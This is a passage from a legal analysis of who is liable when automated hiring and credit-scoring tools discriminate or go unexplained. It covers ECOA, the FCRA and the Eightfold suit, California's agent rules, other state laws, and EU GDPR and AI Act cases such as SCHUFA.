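The CFPB argues that the statute's language does not authorize these claims and that earlier regulators relied only on legislative history (quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, 2026). This argument is better than the Office of Legal Counsel's about Title VII, because Congress wrote a disparate-impact test into Title VII but not into ECOA, which forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited ground. ECOA also lacks words like "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But a Senate committee reporting on the 1976 amendments to ECOA said that *Griggs* should guide how courts apply it, and regulators accepted that view for decades.

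Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether judges will follow the new rule. But ECOA protects creditors that follow a CFPB regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A lender or vendor that stops looking for disparities could try to use that protection, so a private plaintiff might win on what the statute means and still recover nothing for the period when the rule was in force.

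The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It practically ended for-profit lenders' ability to offer special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including choosing a variable because it stands in for race. Disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

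### Explaining a denial

Under ECOA, rejected borrowers have a right to the specific reasons for the decision, which rejected job applicants lack. A creditor must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

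The commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose a lender uses a simple points system:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 65 |
| Existing debt | 40 | 75 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 120 | 175 |

The applicant is 55 points short. Debt accounts for 35 of those points and a short credit history for 15, so the notice should give those two reasons. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, so there is no single correct way to divide the shortfall between debt and income. Two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same denial.

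The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents the creditor from giving accurate reasons for its decision. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned creditors not to pick the closest item from its sample form if that item was not the real reason. Circulars are guidance and do not bind judges, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular.

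The attorney general alleged that Earnest's notices were inaccurate and kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. A lender that uses a vendor's model must give applicants the notice itself, but it may need the vendor to work out the reasons. Unlike an employer that buys a résumé score, the lender therefore has a legal need to demand an explanation from the vendor.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

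The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets job applicants see and dispute the information behind a rejection, though it does not require employers to give reasons. It applies to a "consumer reporting agency", a term unrelated to the law of principal and agent. This is anyone who, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to furnish consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on, for example, a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics", and that is used, or expected to be used, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance or employment.

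If a hiring score is a consumer report, the employer and the vendor must follow a sequence of steps:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report, and gets written permission.
2. The employer certifies to the vendor that it has done this, that it will follow the next step, and that it will not use the report to violate equal-employment law.
3. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer provides a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights.
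4. If the applicant asks, the vendor discloses its file and sources, and it investigates any information that the applicant disputes.

The vendor must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports.

The third step would be hard to reconcile with automated ranking. The Act covers any employment decision that "adversely affects" an applicant, not only a refusal to hire. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold say this includes a lower ranking. If they are right, an employer with 5,000 applicants might have to send thousands of reports before acting on the ranking. A judge could avoid that result by treating the ranking as part of the report and counting only the employer's later decision as adverse.

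### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through a link that contained Eightfold's web address, but she got no interview. On 20 January 2026 she and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, filed their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) in a California state court. One of their lawyers is Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

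They claim that Eightfold's Match Score is a consumer report. The score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and rates how well an applicant fits a job. Kistler and Bhaumik rely on an Eightfold engineer's description of how the company calculates it:

1. A language model compares the text of the applicant's profile with the job description, so it can recognize similar work under different titles.
2. Other models estimate features such as shared skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and resemblance to people who have done the job well.
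3. A final model combines the features into a score, using what happened to tens of millions of earlier pairs of candidates and jobs.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold adds information that applicants never supplied, including social-media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. They cite a privacy policy under which the platform takes professional data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The policy is reasonable evidence that Eightfold collects outside data, but it does not show that any of it entered Kistler's score, which the plaintiffs allege only as something they believe to be true.

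Eightfold says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" and that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 brief in which Eightfold argued that it is a software company that neither uses outside sources to compile dossiers on applicants nor sells reports. Eightfold called the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem".

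Eightfold moved the case to the federal court that is hearing *Mobley*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), so no court has yet accepted or rejected the claim that the Match Score is a consumer report.

### Is Eightfold only a toolmaker?

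Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, supports Eightfold's position, arguing that software vendors build tools and that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to regulate them as reporting agencies. This resembles Workday's assistive defence, and the Ninth Circuit has already accepted a version of it under consumer reporting law. *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) concerned Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders and licensed software that lenders used to check whether it would buy a loan. The software wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale (a sale for less than they owed) as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, partly because the person who uses a tool, not the company that made it, performs the act.

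That decision binds Gonzalez Rogers, but the plaintiffs still have two arguments. First, lenders using Fannie Mae's software supplied the credit reports it analyzed, whereas Eightfold allegedly adds information of its own. Second, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that if Fannie Mae evaluated borrowers at all, it did so to arrange its own loan purchases rather than to furnish reports to others. Eightfold does not fill PayPal's vacancies itself, so its only apparent reason for calculating the score is to give it to PayPal.

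The CFPB once supported the plaintiffs. Its 2024 circular on hiring scores said that a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score. The CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, but the circular's distinction between a vendor that only processes an employer's files and one that keeps its own is still useful. The circular also suggested that collecting people's data to train a model could be enough. That is less persuasive, because data about past applicants is not a report on the current applicant.

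Eightfold may also rely on an exemption for reports that contain only the reporting company's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer. A résumé that the applicant submits through Eightfold might qualify, but information from a single outside source could disqualify the report.

*Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), in which the same federal district court dismissed an FCRA claim, also favors vendors. A LinkedIn feature showed employers the names of people who had worked at the same company as an applicant and might provide a reference (Mintz, 2015). The court held that these lists were not consumer reports. The Match Score is easier to classify as a consumer report because it rates the applicant directly.

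### No disparity, no delegation

An applicant who sues under the FCRA has to show that the vendor furnished a consumer report and failed to follow the required procedures. She does not need pass rates for older and younger people. Nor does she have to prove that the employer delegated its decision, because it is enough that the employer used the score, or was expected to use it, as one factor. Evidence that recruiters read every file and often disagreed with the score would therefore be a poor defence, though it could help Workday in *Mobley*.

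The difference also limits which vendors the FCRA covers. If Candidate Skills Match uses no outside information about the applicant, Workday looks more like Fannie Mae than like Eightfold as the plaintiffs describe it. Workday could then be an agent without being a consumer reporting agency.

The FCRA allows statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation, without proof of financial loss. A class of 200,000 applicants, each with one violation, could claim $20 million to $200 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not act willfully if it follows a reasonable, though mistaken, reading of an unclear provision. Because judges have not decided how the Act applies to hiring scores, Eightfold could lose on the definition and still avoid these damages. The plaintiffs also sue under a California statute that sets a minimum of $10,000 per claim,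 except in class actions.

In federal court, plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people lacked standing to sue over misleading credit files that the company had never sent to anyone. Applicants whose scores reached an employer have a stronger claim to standing, but a missing disclosure form alone may not be a sufficient injury. If the plaintiffs lack standing, the federal court would have to send their case back to the state court where they filed it.

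The FCRA's main weakness for a rejected applicant is that it regulates the accuracy and handling of information, but not whether the information is used fairly. Suppose Eightfold confuses a 55-year-old applicant with someone of the same name who was dismissed for fraud. The FCRA gives her a way to find and correct the error. But if every fact in her file is correct and the model lowers her score because she graduated long ago, she has no error to dispute. The vendor could send every required notice, obtain every required certification and keep using the same model.

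When an applicant asks a reporting company for her file, the Act does not require it to disclose "risk scores or predictors". To see her score, she would have to rely on the employer's separate duty to give her a copy of the report before rejecting her. If that copy had to include the score, she would learn how the software had rated her, which Mobley did not know when he sued. She would still need other people's scores to prove that the model disadvantaged her group.

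## US state rules that name vendors

Congress didn't make clear whether "any agent" in the federal employment statutes covers an outside software company, so Judge Lin had to infer the answer in *Mobley* from older appeals-court decisions. Some states have clearer rules. California's Supreme Court has ruled that outside companies can be liable as agents, and the state's regulators have since included automated screening in their definition of "agent". Colorado has passed an act that names developers of decision software as possible defendants in discrimination suits. In Illinois and New York City, the rules on hiring software apply to the organizations that use it, so a vendor is liable only if a more general law covers the vendor.

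### Raines and the medical questionnaire

An employer offered Kristina Raines a job in California as a food service aide, on condition that she pass a medical screening. The employer used U.S. Healthworks, a large occupational health provider, for the screening. Its questionnaire asked about cancer, mental illness, HIV, pregnancy and many other matters that Raines alleges had no bearing on the job. She declined to give the date of her last menstrual period. According to her complaint, the exam then ended and the employer withdrew the offer.

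Raines settled with the employer but continued the case against U.S. Healthworks. The Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, the court unanimously held that it can, if the business has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf (Jenkins, 2023).

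FEHA defines "employer" to include "any person acting as an agent of an employer, directly or indirectly". U.S. Healthworks read those words to mean that employers answer for their agents, as Workday later read the federal definition. Jenkins found it more natural to read them as making the agent itself an employer, but he accepted that the text was ambiguous and looked for other evidence. California had copied the phrase in 1959 from federal labor-relations law, and by then the National Labor Relations Board had treated several employers' agents as employers in their own right. Jenkins also relied on *Spirt*, *Williams* and *Carparts*, the appeals-court decisions that Lin used eleven months later, and set *Miller* aside because it concerned individual supervisors.

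His policy argument fits software vendors well. A company that sells one expert service to many employers is best placed to correct a discriminatory practice for all of them. It can also afford legal advice and negotiate with its customers, whereas a supervisor usually cannot negotiate with an employer.

U.S. Healthworks objected that an agent acts under its principal's control, so the principal should be liable for the result. This is also the main difficulty with the federal theory. Jenkins replied that the court was interpreting a statute, so the common law of agency was "not determinative". He left open whether the employer's control over the agent's conduct matters at all. The plaintiffs had alleged that control varied from one employer to another, and Workday says something similar about its customers' settings. A vendor in California can still argue about control, but it cannot simply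 rely on the Restatement's definition, as Workday may be able to do under *Darden* for the federal claims.

*Raines* also covers smaller vendors than Title VII's employer definition does, because California's threshold is five employees rather than fifteen. The court did not decide whether agents with fewer than five employees can be liable.

*Raines* was in one respect easier than a dispute about a vendor's résumé ratings, which break the law only if they discriminate. FEHA restricts medical inquiries, so according to the plaintiffs, U.S. Healthworks broke the law just by asking its questions.

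### California's definition of an agent

The California Civil Rights Council, which writes the regulations under FEHA, then applied the idea to software. Its *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an agent as any person who acts on an employer's behalf "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer". That function may be screening applicants, and an automated system may do all or part of it. The rules have applied since 1 October 2025, according to Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues' *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (2025).

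This is Lin's delegation test written as a regulation, and it doesn't mention control. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, complained that a broader earlier draft covered anyone who provided "the administration of automated-decision making systems for an employer's use". The Council left those words out of the final definition, so running the software is not enough by itself to make a vendor an agent, and Workday can still argue that it exercises none of its customers' functions.

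The assistive defence is weaker under the definition of an automated-decision system, which includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about a job. A Candidate Skills Match rating would qualify even if a recruiter made every final choice. That would bring the tool within the regulations, but the applicant would still have to show that the vendor was an agent and that the tool discriminated. The definition excludes spreadsheets and databases unless they make a decision, a distinction similar to the one Lin drew with her spreadsheet example.

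California's definition of an employment agency is also broader than Lin's reading of the federal one. It covers anyone paid to procure "job applicants, employees or opportunities to work", including through an automated system. Workday's Fetch, which brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention, fits that definition better than a tool that rates people who have already applied for the job.

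The regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to a claim or a defence. They do not require testing, although Waddell and colleagues describe them as doing so. Making such evidence relevant complicates the advice to run audits through lawyers. Workday's testing data are privileged in *Mobley*, but a vendor that keeps its results secret will find it hard to use good results in its defence.

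California's new rules also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The data include the scores a system produces and any data used to customize it for a particular employer. A vendor that qualifies as an employer's agent has the same duty, because the rules count agents as employers. This preserves the records that plaintiffs need but gives applicants no new right to see them.

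California legislators have tried to add further duties. SB 7 would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Its author introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. A vendor's liability as an agent comes from FEHA and the regulations, so it does not depend on either bill.

### Applicants outside California

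The plaintiffs in *Mobley* added claims under FEHA for race, sex and age discrimination, although some of them do not live in California. Lin dismissed these claims in March 2026 because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designed and controlled its tools at its California headquarters, and that their applications were screened and rejected from there. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the claims proceed.

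Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. On that view, an applicant rejected by an Ohio employer that FEHA does not cover would have no claim against Workday either. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Lin relied on *Raines* to reject this argument. Under *Raines*, an agent is liable for its own regulated activities even if the employer is not liable.

Workday also objected that California was regulating conduct in other states. Lin answered that wrongful conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives. The state's regulations support her, since they exclude employees outside California "if the allegedly unlawful conduct did not occur in California", which implies that the Act can protect them if it did.

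The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Workday did not contest the allegation about where it designs its tools, but told HR Dive that the tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else". The connection to California may be harder to prove for Spotlight and Fetch, which Workday acquired with HiredScore. The rule is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on where the vendor works. A Texas applicant might have a California claim against Workday but none against an identical vendor that does all its work in Texas.

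If the Ninth Circuit follows *Kleber*, job applicants will lose their federal disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. Older applicants around the country could still continue under California law, because FEHA protects applicants and the state's legislature has declared that plaintiffs may use disparate impact to prove age discrimination. They would need a class action, however, because the opt-in procedure is part of the federal statute.

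### Five other laws compared

| Law | Who is bound | Are assistive tools covered? | Who may sue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers doing business in the state | Yes, if the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | The attorney general, for disclosure, records and review; applicants, under existing discrimination law | 1 January 2027 |
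| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers | Yes; AI includes systems that produce recommendations | Applicants, after filing a charge with the state | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employers; developers must give deployers information | Yes, if the output is a "substantial factor" | The attorney general, for notices; applicants, through the state's human-rights process | AI no defence: 1 October 2026; main notice duties: 1 October 2027 |
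| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | Employers, landlords, lenders and others covered by the state's discrimination law | Yes, if their use has an unjustified disparate impact | Applicants, in court or through the state's civil-rights agency; the state | 15 December 2025 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Only if they "substantially assist or replace" discretion | The city; the law creates no private claim of its own | 1 January 2023; enforced from 5 July 2023 |

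The Illinois act forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring and later employment decisions. Its text refers to effects on "employees", so an employer might argue, as the employer in *Kleber* did successfully, that applicants aren't covered. That argument is weaker here because a ban that expressly covers recruitment and hiring would achieve little if it excluded applicants.

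Neither Illinois nor New Jersey singles out vendors for liability in these rules, but both states forbid anyone to aid or abet discrimination. Aiding-and-abetting liability is narrower than direct liability. New Jersey courts require knowing and substantial assistance, and a vendor may not know that its model disadvantages anyone. An employer can be liable under New Jersey's disparate-impact rules without knowing this, even if the vendor designed the tool and kept its workings secret.

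### What Colorado expects of developers

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

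Developers must tell deployers what their tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limitations are and how people should review its results. The deployer must notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain to the applicant what role the tool played and how to seek a human review. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output". A recruiter who only rereads the score before confirming the rejection would fail that test. However, the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may excuse an employer with thousands of rejected applicants.

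The act also provides that a developer "may be held liable" in a suit under the state's discrimination laws if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for, and the tool "materially influenced" the decision. A vendor's advertising can therefore help establish its liability. A company that promotes a product for ranking job applicants will struggle to argue that a customer misused it by ranking applicants with it. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation.

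Colorado's test of material influence is stricter than Lin's definition of a denied recommendation, which a "low" rating can meet even if no recruiter noticed it. It requires that the deployer used the output in the decision and that the output affected the outcome. But the applicant does not have to show that recruiters nearly always followed the score, as Chang's idea of decisional weight might require. An output that constrains, ranks or scores applicants can be enough.

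By its terms, the act creates no new private right of action, so a vendor could argue that an applicant can sue it only if the older discrimination law already covered the vendor. The applicant could answer that the sentence on developers' liability would then add almost nothing. The applicant's reading gives that sentence more effect, but no court has chosen between the two readings, since the act applies only to decisions made from January 2027.

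### Connecticut's bar on AI as a defence

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's act on 27 May 2026 (Proskauer, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). Since October, the use of automated decision technology has been no defence to a complaint of employment discrimination. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls Connecticut the first state to remove this defence. Connecticut's rule took effect first, but Colorado had enacted a similar one two weeks earlier, and California's AB 316 limits a related defence in civil suits over harm caused by AI.

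The bar is narrow. An employer can no longer defend itself by blaming the software, but it can still deny that the software had a disparate impact or argue that the job justified the criteria. The rule also does not make anyone newly liable. Workday says that its customers make the decisions, and the bar would not prevent that argument because Workday is blaming people rather than AI.

Connecticut's notice duties apply when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Ogletree Deakins. Developers must give deployers the information they need to comply, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. For violations through the end of 2027, the attorney general may give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing, Shipman & Goodwin's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency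 Act* notes.

Connecticut's act makes the "quality, efficacy, recency and scope" of a company's bias testing relevant in discrimination cases (quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*). California's regulations list the same four factors. A vendor that sells in both states therefore has good reason to keep test results it is willing to disclose.

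### How employers avoid Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer to have an independent auditor test a hiring tool each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law binds the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not the vendor as such. It also covers a tool only if its output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a score meets that threshold in three situations:

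1. The employer relies on the score alone.
2. The score counts for more than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer gives a vendor's score a weight of 30 percent, and a recruiter's rating and an experience rating 35 percent each, all on a scale from 0 to 10. The vendor's score has the lowest weight, so judged by the weights alone, the tool is outside the law. But if almost every applicant gets between 6 and 8 on the two human ratings, and the vendor's scores range from 0 to 10, the score can move an applicant's total by 3 points, while the human ratings together can move it by only 1.4. The software then largely determines the order of the applicants, even though the employer has honestly reported the weights.

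An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off has a much weaker case for exemption, because it relies on the score alone for those people. An employer whose recruiters stop reading a ranked list after 500 names can say that they were free to continue. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt, and they do not have to tell the city or the applicants when they decide that they are.

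Very few employers have published evidence of compliance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. An outsider cannot tell whether the rest broke the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell below the threshold.

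The city has done little to check whether employers comply with its rules on hiring tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as Mills reports. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. This is poor evidence that employers were complying, because operators on the city's 311 line misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

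The department has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Better enforcement would not change the threshold, and it would add little for applicants like Mobley, because the required audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability, and the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach.

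### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to limit state AI regulation by executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also criticized Colorado's original act in the order, and the state replaced the act five months later.

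An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In late November 2026 there was still no federal law on AI in hiring, according to Mills, and employers faced a patchwork of state and local rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start of Colorado's new act.

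General discrimination laws such as California's FEHA and New Jersey's are better protected from federal preemption than statutes written only for AI. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A general federal ban on state AI regulation might also leave them in force, because they apply to paper tests as well as AI models. The greater threat to them is the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument against disparate-impact liability. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds the states, so a court that applied the argument to Title VII could extend it to these laws' rules on racial impact. Their rules on age would be much less vulnerable.

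## How EU law divides responsibility

An American applicant who sues a vendor has to show that the vendor fits a legal category, such as agent, creditor or consumer reporting agency. In the European Union, a vendor of screening software nearly always has duties of its own, because two laws assign duties by role and don't require proof of agency. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how personal data is handled. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as product-safety law regulates machines. But regulators enforce most of these duties, and a rejected applicant who wants compensation for discrimination usually has to rely on older laws that mainly bind the employer.

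### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller determines "the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its documented instructions. An employer that collects job applications is normally a controller, and the vendor that hosts them is normally a processor. Two companies that determine the purposes and means together are joint controllers.

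A processor under the GDPR resembles an agent at common law, since it acts for someone else and takes instructions. At common law, a vendor that is not under its customer's control may not be an agent, which helps it avoid liability. However, under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing and takes on a controller's full duties.

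It is hard to say which choices count as "means". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, lets a processor choose technical details such as the software. It reserves the essential choices for the controller, including which data to use and how long to keep them. A vendor whose model determines which facts in a résumé matter comes close to making an essential choice. A vendor that trains its own product on job applications sent to many employers probably goes beyond a processor's role, because the training serves the vendor's purposes. It could then be a controller for the training and a processor for the scoring.

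An employer also cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that it cannot see inside the model. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's highest court held that a company with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller of visitors' data, although Facebook gave it only anonymous statistics. The company had helped set the parameters for those statistics, much as an employer configures a screening tool.

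### Providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider is usually the vendor. A "deployer", such as an employer, uses the system under its own authority. An employer that builds and uses its own hiring model is both a provider and a deployer.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes most hiring software, if it does one of three things:

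- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants might do the last of these without realizing it. It would then have a provider's duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

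The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is meant to help such employers. The original provider must give the new one technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing, and regulators can fine it for refusing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms of use, and the employer would then have a provider's obligations but little of the information it needs to meet them.

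### SCHUFA's score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also made its own version of the assistive defence, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

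Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, applied that wording in three steps:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
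2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, because software calculated it from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. A bank that "draws strongly" on a score in this way makes the score itself significant.

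The Court treated the decision as made at the moment of scoring, so the loan officer's later involvement is largely irrelevant to whether the decision was automated. The bank's behavior matters only at the third step, as evidence of how much the score counts.

The Court chose this reading to prevent what it called a "lacuna in legal protection". If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA could tell a borrower who asked for its reasoning that it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score to her, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

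The Court held that such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. It left the German court to decide whether German law provided such authorization.

The judgment makes a vendor's legal position depend on how its customers use its output. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court accepted the German court's description of the banks' reliance on the score, and MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the score's effect depends mainly on how lenders behave. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 people whose score is below a threshold, and another refuses 60. The same score may be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not to the second. SCHUFA would have to investigate how its customers use the score or treat every score as a decision.

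### How the reasoning compares with Mobley

Judge Lin was also worried that responsibility could be lost when one company understands the software and another has the formal power to decide. Nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination in her hypothetical about graduates of historically Black colleges, just as nobody would have to explain the score in the Court of Justice's example. Both courts therefore refused to treat the vendor's part as mere preparation.

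The factual test in *SCHUFA* is stricter than Lin's participation test and closer to Chang's idea of decisional weight, because the score must play "a determining role" in the outcome. But OQ did not have to show that the bank had delegated anything to SCHUFA or had any control over it, or that there was a disparity between groups. Article 22 also gave her less, because it restricts automated decisions and entitles people to information and human review but does not make a biased score discriminatory in law.

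Hiring software does not always fit the *SCHUFA* pattern. SCHUFA was a controller that sent its score to another controller. A vendor that scores résumés on an employer's instructions is more likely to be a processor, so the law treats the scoring as the employer's. That narrows the gap, because the employer must answer for the score and obtain any explanation from its vendor. Under the judgment, a recruiter's final sign-off may still not be enough to avoid Article 22 if the score determines who gets an interview, though the employer could reply that the Court was addressing a case with three separate parties. A vendor that adds outside data about applicants, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold does, looks more like SCHUFA.

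### What the applicant can find out

When Article 22 applies, the controller must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court hearing her case, the information she received suggested she was creditworthy.

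That court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice focused on whether she could understand the explanation, and held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how. It may be able to do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result.

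From such an explanation, a job applicant who scored 41 against a cut-off of 50 might learn that two more years of experience would have raised her score to 52, so she would know what to contest. But the explanation may not reveal discrimination, because the controller chooses which changes to report. The controller could report the effect of more experience and leave out how her score would change if she had graduated 20 years later.

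A controller can no longer refuse access automatically by citing trade secrecy. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court of Justice of the EU also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. Unlike the right of access in the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, the GDPR's right extends to the profile itself, so an applicant in Mobley's position could ask for his score before suing anyone.

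### Symbolic human involvement

Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision, so companies have a reason to add a reviewer. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much such a reviewer has to do. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers, accusing them of fraud. It said employees on its risk team had investigated each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

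The Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not established the employees' qualifications, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. In a companion ruling, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares.

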